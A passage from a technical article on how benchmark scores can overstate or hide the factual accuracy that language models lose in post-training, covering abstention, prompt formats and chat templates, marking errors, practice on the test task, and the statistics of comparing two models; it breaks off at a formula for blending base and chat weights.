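# Measurement artifacts that inflate or hide the factual cost of alignment

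## What the factual cost of alignment is and how a score can misstate it

The factual cost of alignment is the accuracy on factual questions that a language model loses when its developers train it to be a well-behaved assistant. Definitions of "well-behaved" vary, but many researchers start from "helpful, honest and harmless", the three words that Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) chose in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. A loss of accuracy would conflict with that goal, since the paper's first requirement for an honest model is that it give accurate information. Some published comparisons show a factual cost, some show none, and some show a gain. These results are hard to interpret because test scores depend on many things besides knowledge, and training an assistant changes many of them.

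### From base model to chat model

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, mostly from the internet. It learns many facts from this training, but it doesn't learn to state them consistently when someone asks.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of this. It describes how OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. When given a few lines of code and asked what the list C was for, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options, lettered A to D, instead of an answer. This is sensible as a prediction of text, since options often follow such a question on a web page. GPT-3 did answer the question on about half of its attempts, so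 it had the ability, though not reliably.

Post-training is everything that developers do to the model after this stage. It usually begins with fine-tuning on example answers: people write good replies to a set of prompts (about 13,000 prompts in the case of InstructGPT), and the model learns to predict those replies. Preference optimisation comes next. In the version known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several replies to the same prompt, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred reply the higher score. For a prompt $x$, a preferred reply $y_w$ and a less preferred reply $y_l$, the reward model's loss is

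$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred reply pulls ahead. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model towards replies with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. In the form that Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, uses, the loss is again $-\log \sigma(m)$, but the margin $m$ comes from the language model's own probabilities:

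$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. (Yuan also divides each log-probability by the length of the reply.) Training therefore makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Either route produces a chat model, which is a base model post-trained to answer a user in conversation.

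Neither loss contains a term for facts. Training favors a true statement only if people, or a model standing in for them, preferred the reply that contained it, and people judge style as well as content. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to reward humility about what one can know, and they suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedges. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it, discussed the weights and distances involved, and only then mentioned that the pumpkin might break. GPT-3 answered that pumpkins are strong magnets. Ouyang and colleagues warn that the GPT-3 samples do not fully reflect its ability, because they had not prompted it to answer questions. In this comparison, then, hedging may make InstructGPT look less informed than it is, and the prompt may do the same for GPT-3.

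### The alignment tax and its formula

"Alignment tax" began as a broader term. The EA Forum's reference entry *alignment tax* defines it as any additional cost of making an AI system aligned, relative to an unaligned one. Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT team, separates three costs in his essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*: the effort of alignment, the delay before release, and the loss of performance. He worries about lost performance mainly for commercial reasons, since customers who care about a lost ability can move to a less aligned competitor. The discussion below covers only this performance tax, and the factual cost is the part of it that concerns correct answers to factual questions.

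The usual formula is a subtraction. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it for a pre-trained model and its safety-trained successor, both scored on the same set of tests:

$$\text{tax} = S_{\text{earlier}} - S_{\text{later}}$$

A positive number is a loss, and a negative number is a gain, which Askell and colleagues call a "bonus". Ouyang and colleagues found positive taxes for InstructGPT on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Readers should check that a paper uses "alignment tax" in this sense, because *The Alignment Tax* (2026) uses it for a loss of variety. That paper samples many answers to the same question and counts the distinct meanings among them, which requires no answer key.

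The difference between the two scores can be read as lost knowledge only if the prompt suits both models equally well, both are equally ready to answer, and the marking recognises right answers from either equally well. The difference must also be larger than chance would produce. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Post-training upsets the first three conditions because it is meant to change how a model interprets a prompt, when it declines to answer and how it phrases its answers. Sun and colleagues attribute the alignment tax to interference between training objectives, but concede that refusal tuning and benchmark sensitivity can also contribute.

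In an early study, Askell and colleagues measured how much a long prompt full of polite, helpful conversations lowered scores on Lambada, a test of predicting the final word of a passage. The prompt lowered scores slightly, but formatting details changed them much more.

### Four parts of a measured difference

A difference between two scores on a factual test can have four parts.

The first is a change in recoverable knowledge, meaning the facts that a model will state correctly under at least one reasonable prompt, whatever it says by default. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) draws a related distinction between encoding a fact, which requires reproducing it in only one suitable context, and knowing it, which requires answering however the question is phrased. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that scores computed from a model's internal state identify right answers better than anything visible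 from outside, with an average relative gap of 40% across three models. A fact that only such internal scores can detect does not count as recoverable, because no prompt gets the model to state it.

A score also depends on how well the prompt suits the model. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a standard knowledge test with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. The largest GPT-3 scored 43.9% with a few-shot prompt, which shows solved examples before the question, and about 37.7% with a zero-shot prompt, which shows none. The model was the same in both cases, so the change of prompt alone made a difference of about six points, which is as large as many alignment taxes.

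The third part is willingness to answer. A model that could state a fact may instead abstain, replying "I don't know" or "I have no comment". Post-training can make abstentions more or less common without changing what the model knows.

The last part is marking error, where the scoring program rejects a right answer or accepts a wrong one. In one of Yuan's tasks, a model had to extract details from company filings. At one stage of training, the model's accuracy was 61.6% under strict matching and 98.8% when "Item 1" and "1" counted as the same answer. Strict marking doesn't explain every drop, because another of Yuan's tasks lost 30 points by the end of training even under the same lenient marking.

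All this fits into one line of bookkeeping. Let $K$ be the number of questions on a test whose answers a model can state under some reasonable prompt. From these, take away $P$, the answers that the prompt in use fails to bring out, $A$, the answers that the model withholds, and $E$, the right answers marked wrong (less any points that wrong answers or lucky guesses collect). What remains is the score, $S = K - P - A - E$. The tax on that test is then

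$$(K_1 - K_2) + (P_2 - P_1) + (A_2 - A_1) + (E_2 - E_1)$$

with 1 for the earlier model and 2 for the later. Only the first bracket is lost knowledge. The others are measurement artifacts, if the question is what the model still knows.

In a hypothetical test of 100 factual questions, a base model gets 60 right and the chat model made from it gets 54 right, so the tax is six points. The tester then examines the six lost answers. Two were lost because of format. In one, the chat model continued the bare, unfamiliar prompt as text instead of answering it, and in the other it wrote a correct full sentence but the marking program accepted only a single word. On three more questions it said "I don't know", though it answers all three correctly when the tester presses it. On the sixth it gives a wrong answer under every prompt the tester can think of.

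| Invented example, 100 questions | Base model | Chat model | Share of the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts the model can state ($K$) | 60 | 59 | 1 |
| Missed because of the prompt ($P$) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Withheld by abstention ($A$) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Right but marked wrong ($E$) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Score ($S$) | 60 | 54 | 6 |

The reported cost is six times the knowledge lost. Artifacts can also make the cost look smaller. Some of the base model's zeros may be artifacts, since base models, unlike chat models, tend to respond to a question by writing four more options. Suppose the tester shows the base model a few solved examples and its score rises to 64. Then it could state 64 facts all along, against the chat model's 59, and post-training lost five facts, not one as the first reading suggested. The original scores of 60 and 54 are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from them alone which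 case is true.

The nearest real counterpart is a study of medical fine-tuning. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the base model Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions. Its accuracy fell from 65.03% to 43.95% on general trivia, where it had to write an answer that matched the key exactly. On the non-medical part of MMLU, where it only had to choose an option, accuracy went from 64.82% to 65.51%. Chen and colleagues then took 300 trivia questions that the base model had answered correctly but the fine-tuned model was marked wrong on. They classed 77.3% of the fine-tuned model's answers as mismatches of format or length. When the prompt included four solved examples, the model answered 90.0% of the 300 correctly. This is good evidence that it retained most of those facts, but it doesn't measure the net loss, because the sample excludes questions that only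 the fine-tuned model answered correctly. The proportions also may not carry over to alignment training, which differs from medical fine-tuning.

The cause of a lower factual score determines how to fix it. If the model has lost a fact, it needs different training. If the prompt suits the model poorly, a different prompt may be enough. If the answer was marked incorrectly, the model needs no change. The distinction matters less to a user who asks a question and gets "I don't know", because they have no answer even if a better prompt would have produced one.

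### When "I don't know" is both an error and a truth

Tests also differ in whether they penalize abstention. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions, written to elicit popular misconceptions, in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracies. It counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that abstains is scored as truthful.

One TruthfulQA question is what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest GPT-3 model answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. If a chat model replies "I don't know", an ordinary quiz with the answer key "the mirror breaks" gives it zero, the same as for an error, but TruthfulQA counts the reply as truthful, even if the model could have given the right answer. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a model that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful by their definition,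 so they also rate whether answers are informative.

The two rules can give opposite results in the invented example. Leaving aside the format errors and the lost fact, we can suppose that the chat model abstains on the three questions it could have answered and on ten of the 40 that the base model got wrong. Its score on an ordinary quiz falls from 60 to 57. If each of the base model's wrong answers asserted something false, the share of truthful answers rises from 60% to 70%. Both changes occur because the model abstains more often, although it has learned nothing.

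Some researchers put tests of both kinds under one heading. *KARMA* (2026), an experiment in training chat models on conversational data, measures "factual capability" with MMLU and TruthfulQA. Scores on the two tests can move in opposite directions. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) varies the strength of alignment with a single number. Raising that number from 0 to 2 lowered the MMLU score of a model built on Qwen2.5-7B from 71.39 to 69.31 and raised its TruthfulQA score from 56.37 to 61.05. The paper suggests that training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness made the model more truthful. That may be right, but the scores fit other explanations too, and they do not show that abstention played a part. Averaging the two scores would show a gain of 1.3 points and hide the loss on MMLU.

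## Choosing the models to compare and the number of questions

To measure a factual cost, a tester compares two models' scores on a set of questions. The choice of models determines which stages of training could have caused a difference in scores, and the number of questions determines how small a difference the test can detect.

### What each pair of models can show

The most obvious comparison is between a base model and the finished chat model. It measures how much accuracy a user gains or loses by choosing one over the other, but it can't show that alignment caused the difference. Developers usually also train the chat model on instruction data covering many subjects, on step-by-step reasoning, and on example answers that may contain facts missing from the base model's training text. Any of these can raise a factual score. Reasoning training, for example, should help with the MMLU questions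 that need calculation. If alignment lowers the score by four points and the rest of post-training raises it by five, the comparison shows a gain of one point.

The mix of instruction data alone can change a model's score. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an openly published post-training recipe, compares versions of a fine-tuned model that each lack one part of the data. The version without synthetic examples written for invented personas scored 30.1 on a mathematics test, and the version without mathematics data scored 23.5. This 6.6-point difference is unrelated to alignment. The effect also depends on the test, since the two versions had almost the same MMLU scores (62.4 and 62.2).

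A narrower comparison is between the fine-tuned model and the same model after preference optimisation. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) used it in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They fine-tuned the base model OpenLLaMA-3B on conversations, then repeatedly sampled several replies to each prompt, kept the one that a reward model scored highest, and trained on it. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse. Scores on a group of question-answering tests, which included school science questions, first rose and then fell, so the size of the measured gain, and possibly whether there was one, depended on when training stopped. This comparison also leaves out any losses from the fine-tuning stage.

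The third option is to compare one model with and without safety training. Sun and colleagues did this by training two finished chat models on 10,000 safety examples, although their formula uses pre-trained models. The MMLU score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 71.07 to 70.00 with fine-tuning, or to 66.21 with DPO. These drops measure the effect of extra safety training, because the starting score already includes any loss from Meta's own alignment work.

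Further training of any kind can lower a score, so a tester also needs a control model trained for equally long on data unrelated to safety. In another condition of the same experiment, Sun and colleagues mixed 10,000 general-purpose examples into the safety fine-tuning, and the Llama model's MMLU score fell another 2.6 points, to 67.43. It would be odd to attribute that extra drop to safety. With DPO, the same kind of mixing brought the score back up to 71.36.

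The cleanest design is to take one fine-tuned checkpoint (a saved copy of the model at some point in training) and train two copies of it for the same length of time, using alignment data for only one. Outsiders can rarely do this for a commercial model because it requires the intermediate checkpoint. Someone who has only the base model and the chat model can still measure a difference, but should attribute it to post-training as a whole.

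### Practice with the test task

Even a well-chosen pair of models may differ in how much they were trained on the kind of question in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call such training "training on the test task". A developer can do this by including exam-style questions in the training data, or by choosing the data according to how it affects benchmark scores. This differs from cheating, where the test questions themselves leak into the training data. The model gets better at picking one of four lettered options, and its score rises even if it has learned no new facts.

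Practice with the test format during post-training can hide a factual cost. Suppose a base model could state the answers to 66 of 100 questions but scores 60 because it handles the multiple-choice format badly. Post-training makes it lose four of those facts but gives it enough practice with the format that the chat model scores 62. The measured tax is minus two, which looks like a gain, although the true tax is four.

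Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and split them by whether they were trained before or after November 2023. Around that time, developers began to describe practices such as adding instruction data to pre-training. With the same amount of training compute, the newer models scored 7.3 points higher on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school math problems.

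To correct for this, they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data before each test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap between them shrank to 0.5 points on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero. As a check, they deliberately created a gap by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the task. The copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU, but the lead fell to 0.6 points after both groups received the full fine-tuning.

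When the models had to pick a lettered option, the newer ones led by 12.0 points on ARC, a test of school science questions. When the program compared the probabilities of the answers' full texts, the lead was about a tenth of a point. The newer models were better at the format and did not necessarily know more. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, and equal practice reduced the newer models' lead on MMLU from 6.3 points to 0.1. They suggest that developers tuned chat models to please human judges in early and mid 2023, and later used post-training openly to raise benchmark scores. If so, a comparison of base and chat models could show a loss for a 2023 model and a gain for a later one even if the factual cost of alignment had not changed.

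In a follow-up, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 models, including base models and their instruction-tuned versions, on 24 tests. They ranked the models first as released and then after fine-tuning each one on the training questions for that test. Average agreement between the tests' rankings, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones), rose from 0.52 to 0.76. In one question-answering ranking, the base model Qwen2.5-14B came second as released and its instruction-tuned version came 24th. After both were fine-tuned on the training questions, they came third and fourth. Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version went from first and 17th to first and second. For these pairs, this fine-tuning removed most of what looked like a large loss from post-training, though ranks don't show how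 big the differences in score were.

The correction works well only if the practice material resembles the test. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question, a practice set of mostly four-option questions reduced the newer models' lead only from 3.6 points to 2.4. Wang and Heckel (2026) object in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that the choice of material can change the result. They fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the source.

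Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs almost no practice material. The model first learns the format through reinforcement learning on a single solved example. It then practises on the test questions without seeing the answers, and is rewarded whenever its answer matches the majority of its own attempts. In published scores, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reasoning training beat the base model by 27 points on average. After this practice the gap almost vanished, though models trained on the outputs of a stronger model kept an advantage. These results are all from mathematics. On a test like TruthfulQA, the majority answer may well be the popular misconception, which the method would then reinforce.

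Practice can also restore facts that post-training erased, if the practice questions contain them, and the corrected comparison then misses a real loss. Testers who use the correction should therefore choose practice questions that share the test's format but not its facts. They should also report the scores from before practice, because people will use the model in that state.

### How many questions a comparison needs

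The questions on a test are a sample of all those it might have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool, so that the score is an estimate with a margin of error. For answers marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share of right answers and $n$ the number of questions. At 50% accuracy, the 817 questions of TruthfulQA give a standard error of 1.75 points. A test of 14,041 questions, roughly the size of the part of MMLU used for testing, gives 0.42.

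If two models have unrelated errors, the standard error of the difference between their scores is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. With 817 questions, that is 2.47 points. At the usual 5% level, a difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, or 4.85 points. But a test would miss a true loss of that size about half the time, because chance would push the measured loss below the threshold. For an 80% chance of detection, the true loss must be at least 2.80 standard errors, or 6.9 points.

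Both models normally answer the same questions, and a paired analysis takes advantage of this. Let $b$ be the share of questions that only the earlier model gets right, and $c$ the share that only the later model gets right. The loss is $b - c$, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to $b$ or $c$, so the standard error shrinks as the models agree more. Two unrelated models with 50% accuracy would disagree on about half the questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of real models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of a single model's score. At 50% accuracy, this means the two models disagree on about a quarter of the questions. A model and its post-trained version may disagree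 less, so the table also includes a hypothetical case of 10% disagreement.

| Questions | Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant loss | Loss detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 817 | Unpaired | 2.47 | 4.85 | 6.93 |
| 817 | Paired, 25% disagreement | 1.75 | 3.43 | 4.90 |
| 817 | Paired, 10% disagreement | 1.11 | 2.17 | 3.10 |
| 14,041 | Unpaired | 0.60 | 1.17 | 1.67 |
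| 14,041 | Paired, 25% disagreement | 0.42 | 0.83 | 1.18 |
| 14,041 | Paired, 10% disagreement | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

(All values are in percentage points, at 50% accuracy. The paired rows leave out the small term $(b-c)^2$.)

With 817 questions, a tester would usually miss a three-point loss. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference 80% of the time takes 969 questions, but that example uses scores that vary less than right-or-wrong marks. If the test uses right-or-wrong marks and the two models' marks differ on 25% of the questions, the same formula gives about 2,180.

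Readers can apply Wang's rule to published results, which often give only the two averages. In the Qwen2.5-7B example at the end of the previous section, stronger alignment lowered the MMLU score by 2.08 points and raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.68. If the testers ran both tests in full, the MMLU drop is well beyond chance, since the threshold at that accuracy is about 0.8 points. The TruthfulQA gain exceeds the paired threshold of 3.4 points but falls just short of the unpaired threshold of 4.8.

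These figures can be wrong because models that write out their answers may answer differently each time, which adds noise. On a coding test with 164 questions, Wang finds that a difference must reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison, 8 in a paired one, and only 2 to 4 in a paired one that averages many answers to each question. Miller also recommends averaging, and warns against making the model less random instead, because that changes the behaviour being tested.

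The other problem is that questions may come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. A factual test that asks for each fact in several wordings has the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles it by resampling questions together with all their paraphrases. It also cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

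### Showing that a cost is small

Finding no significant loss does not show that the loss is zero. With 817 questions and an unpaired analysis, a four-point loss would usually be reported as "no significant difference". The same caution applies to null results such as DeepMind's for its dialogue model Sparrow on MMLU. To show that a loss is small, the tester has to assume that it is large and see whether the data rule that out. This is called an equivalence test, and a study of preference training on the model Qwen3.5-4B used such tests.

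The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests. With a limit of five points, it goes as follows.

1. Before seeing any scores, the tester fixes the limit: a change smaller than five points in either direction will count as negligible.
2. The tester runs both models on the same questions and computes the loss $d$ and its paired standard error.
3. The first test assumes that the true loss is five points or more. The tester rejects this if $(5 - d)/\text{SE}$ is greater than 1.645, which would happen at most 5% of the time if the assumption were true.
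4. The second test assumes a true gain of five points or more, and the tester rejects it if $(d + 5)/\text{SE}$ is greater than 1.645.
5. If both tests reject, the tester can claim that the change is smaller than five points.

The tester can get the same answer more quickly by checking whether the whole interval within 1.645 standard errors of $d$ lies between −5 and 5. This is a 90% interval, because it leaves out 5% at each end. The risk of a false claim of equivalence is still only 5%, since the true change can't be both a large loss and a large gain.

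Suppose that the chat model scores two points below the base model.

| Comparison | Standard error | 90% interval for the loss | Within five points? | Significant loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 817 questions, unpaired | 2.47 | −2.1 to 6.1 | Not shown | No |
| 817 questions, paired | 1.75 | −0.9 to 4.9 | Yes | No |
| 14,041 questions, paired | 0.42 | 1.3 to 2.7 | Yes | Yes |

The top row is inconclusive, because the true change could be anything from a small gain to a loss of six points. In the bottom row, the model has lost accuracy, but by less than five points, so it still counts as "equivalent", which here means only that the change is within the limit.

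A small test may also fail to show equivalence when alignment has not reduced accuracy. If two models are equally accurate, the unpaired comparison on 817 questions will establish equivalence only about 29% of the time, and the paired comparison about 77% of the time.

On a four-option test, a model that has lost a fact still guesses right a quarter of the time, so a five-point limit allows a loss of almost seven facts per hundred questions. On a very hard test, a model can forget every answer it knew and still pass a five-point limit. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got only 3.33% right in Sun and colleagues' experiments on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions and expects written answers. For such a test, the limit should be a fraction of the starting score. Testers should also try the whole procedure on two sets of answers from the same model, where the true difference is zero,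 as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does.

### Training runs and averages

All the standard errors so far treat the two models as fixed. That is appropriate for testing whether a particular released model has lost facts, but not enough for a claim about an alignment method, because repeating the training with a different random seed would produce a somewhat different model. Wang lists seeds, training settings and the number of training steps among the sources of noise, and notes that over a few steps the noise can exceed the signal.

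More questions don't reduce the variation between training runs. Suppose that repeated runs of one recipe give scores with a standard deviation of one point (an invented figure). With a single run and 14,041 questions, the standard error of the recipe's effect is $\sqrt{0.42^2 + 1^2}$, about 1.09 points, and the smallest significant loss rises from 0.83 to 2.1 points. Averaging five runs would lower the standard error to about 0.6. Training only one model per method gives no estimate of this variation, and a small difference between two methods may be due to the seeds.

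Averaging over different tests can hide a loss even when each score is precise. Sun and colleagues report an "average gain" of 33.9% over ten tests for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after safety fine-tuning. But the model's SimpleQA score fell from 3.33 to 0.79, a loss of three quarters of its right answers, and its MMLU score fell from 73.5 to 72.0. The average matches the mean of the ten relative changes, and a single safety test that rose from 16.0 to 64.2 accounts for 30 of the 33.9 points. Sun and colleagues tell readers to interpret the average together with the separate results.

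The same thing can happen inside one test. A model that lost ten points in an MMLU subject with 100 questions would lose only 0.07 points overall. But testing each of the 57 subjects separately at the 5% level would produce about three false alarms on average, even if nothing had changed. The remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test. *evalci* (2026), which describes a program for such analyses, re-examined a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after such a correction. A claim that no subject lost more than the limit needs no correction, because every subject has to pass its own equivalence test. But a subject with 100 questions has a paired standard error of about five points, so no result from it could pass with a five-point limit.

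## Choosing a prompt format: few-shot examples and chat templates

A tester who has chosen two models and a set of questions still has to decide how to format the prompts. If the format lowers one model's score by four points, adding more questions will shrink the margin of error, but the format will still lower the score by about four points.

### One question in three formats

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the tester has two solved examples, about France and Kenya. Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's. These markers and the rules for placing them make up the chat template, which differs between model families.

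| Format | What the model receives, in order |
|---|---|
| Plain few-shot text | "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer: Paris", then the same for Kenya and Nairobi, then "Question: What is the capital of Australia? Answer:" |
| Examples in one user turn | A marker that opens the user's turn, all of the text above, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn |
| Examples as separate turns | A user turn with the question about France, an assistant turn with "Paris", the same pair of turns for Kenya, a user turn with the question about Australia, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn |

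The template can also hold the question alone, with no examples. This zero-shot form is the closest to how people use a chat model.

Plain few-shot text suits a base model because the model learned only to predict text. Many web pages contain lists of questions with short answers, and after two one-word answers the most likely continuation is a third. The examples therefore lead the model to give an answer next, and one of similar length.

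A zero-shot prompt conveys neither, so it underrates the base model, as it did when GPT-3 scored about six points lower on MMLU without examples. *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, a post by Erkan on the blog of the AI company Aleph Alpha, gives an example from a mathematics test. A base model correctly worked out that a girl had 16 seashells, then repeated the question and answered 8. The test required the number after four hash signs, so the model got no credit for the 16. Readers should also check what "zero-shot" means in a given paper, because some tests have examples built in, as in TruthfulQA's standard question-and-answer prompt.

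Conversely, plain few-shot text lacks the marker that opened the assistant's turn before each of the chat model's replies in post-training, so it falls outside that part of the model's training. The model can often still handle such text because it was once a base model, but several things can go wrong.

The model may open with a chatty sentence, such as "Sure! The capital of Australia is Canberra", when the marking program accepts only "Canberra". A length limit makes this worse by cutting off the reply before the answer. *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (2024), which compares base and chat models, allowed 15 tokens per answer in one set-up. The model may also answer correctly and then write a new question or the user's next message, and a program that reads the whole output can then mark the answer wrong.

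Misplaced spaces cause a less visible failure. Most models have one token for a word with a space before it and another for the same word without. The natural continuation is a space and then "Canberra" after "Answer:", but "Canberra" with no space after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. If the testing program puts the space in the wrong place, it measures the probability of a sequence that was rare in the model's training data. The probabilities of the right and wrong options may then fall by different amounts.

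Even with the template, the chat model may comment on the examples or answer all three questions when the examples are all in one user turn. Putting each example in its own user and assistant turns makes this less likely, because the conversation then contains two one-word replies by the assistant.

### Settings in EleutherAI's evaluation harness

Many published scores come from the lm-evaluation-harness, a free program from the research group EleutherAI that builds the prompts, runs the model and marks the answers. The *Chat Templates* page of its documentation lists the main settings for prompt format.

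| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `--num_fewshot 5` | Puts five solved examples before the question |
| `--apply_chat_template` | Wraps the prompt in the model's template, turns the examples into separate turns, and removes the space before the answer |
| `--fewshot_as_multiturn false` | Keeps the template but doesn't split the examples into separate turns |
| `--system_instruction` | Adds an instruction at the start of the conversation |
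| `gen_prefix` | Starts the model's reply with fixed words, such as "The answer is:" |

Without `--apply_chat_template`, a chat model receives plain text, so running the same command for both models gives both of them the format that suits the base model. Adding the template for the chat model alone changes the markers, the arrangement of the examples and the spacing at once. To find out which of these matters, a tester has to change them one at a time, and `--fewshot_as_multiturn false` helps with that.

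The other settings can also make a comparison unequal. The documentation's sample system instruction tells the model to answer by selecting the correct option. If only the chat model receives it, that model has information about the task that the base model lacks. A fixed opening for the answer is easier to apply to both models, because the harness adds it to the end of the prompt when there is no template. It also prevents most chatty openings.

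Some models are available only through an interface that accepts a list of messages and applies the template itself. The harness can't compare the probabilities of answer options through such an interface, so the tester has to let the model write its answer. When the model is compared with a base model, the two may then differ in how they are scored as well as in how they are prompted.

### Three costs from one pair of models

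The following scores are invented. They show how far the choice of format can move the alignment tax when neither model changes.

| Invented example, % correct | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, question alone | 55 | not run |
| Plain few-shot text | 70 | 66 |
| Chat template, question alone | not run | 70 |

When both models get plain few-shot text, the tax is $70 - 66 = 4$ points. When both get the bare question, with the chat model's question in its template, the tax is $55 - 70 = -15$ points, which looks like a large gain from post-training. When each model gets the format in which it scored better, the tax is $70 - 70 = 0$.

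The three estimates differ in $P$, the first section's term for answers that a prompt fails to bring out. Plain few-shot text misses at least four points of the chat model's knowledge, and the bare question misses at least 15 points of the base model's. Zero is the best of the three estimates for judging what the chat model still knows. The other two are useful for choosing between the models in practice. A developer who plans to use few-shot text will lose four points by choosing the chat model, while a user who never writes examples will gain 15 by choosing it.

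Published studies often prompt base and instruction-tuned models differently. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) gives base models a statement to complete and instruction-tuned models a direct question, in the chat template if the model has one. This matches each prompt to the model's training, but the difference in scores then reflects both the training and the prompt, and readers can't separate the two effects without further runs.

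### Direct tests on factual questions

In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) directly tested how chat templates affect models' answers to factual questions. They collected 3,300 four-option quiz questions in six languages and ran 30 models on them in EleutherAI's harness. The prompt was the question alone, and the option with the highest probability counted as the model's answer. They then repeated the test with chat templates and reported results for 27 of the models.

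On the English questions, the template lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B from 50% to 37% and raised that of Olmo-3.1-32B from 45% to 54%. With so many questions, chance is very unlikely to explain either change. On the French questions, the published scores rose for 15 of the 27 models, fell for 11 and stayed the same for one, and the average change was almost exactly zero. Testers therefore can't correct for the template by adjusting every model's score in the same direction, though it can change a single model's score by more than ten percentage points.

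The study has no pairs of base and chat models, so it measures the effect of format, not an alignment tax. But if a base model scored 50%, comparing it with Qwen3.5-27B would show no tax when Qwen3.5-27B is prompted in plain text and a 13-point tax when it is prompted in its chat template. The score may drop in the template because Qwen3.5 models can reason at length before answering, which may make them unlikely to start a reply there with a bare answer.

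Results from mathematics also suggest that the template is not always the fairer choice. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 questions with one solved example and left the template out because it lowered the accuracy of all six. The paper also notes that earlier code for similar experiments applied a template to three Qwen models but not to a Llama model, so the format varied within one set of results.

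Some evidence suggests that prompt format is only part of the explanation. In *The Price of Format* (2025), a base model outperformed all of its instruction-tuned variants on MMLU and on WebQuestions, a test of short factual questions. Changing the prompt format helped little, and the paper suggests that alignment may have impaired the recall of facts. A gap that persists across several formats is better evidence of a real loss than a gap under one. However, the result covers only the formats tested, and on WebQuestions a scoring program that penalises long answers could produce the same gap under all of them.

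### Blending base and chat weights

The broadest evidence on few-shot prompts comes from İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*. They wanted to see what happens between the base model and the chat model, but developers rarely release the checkpoints from that stage. So they created intermediate models by mixing the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training:

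$$W_\lambda = W_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

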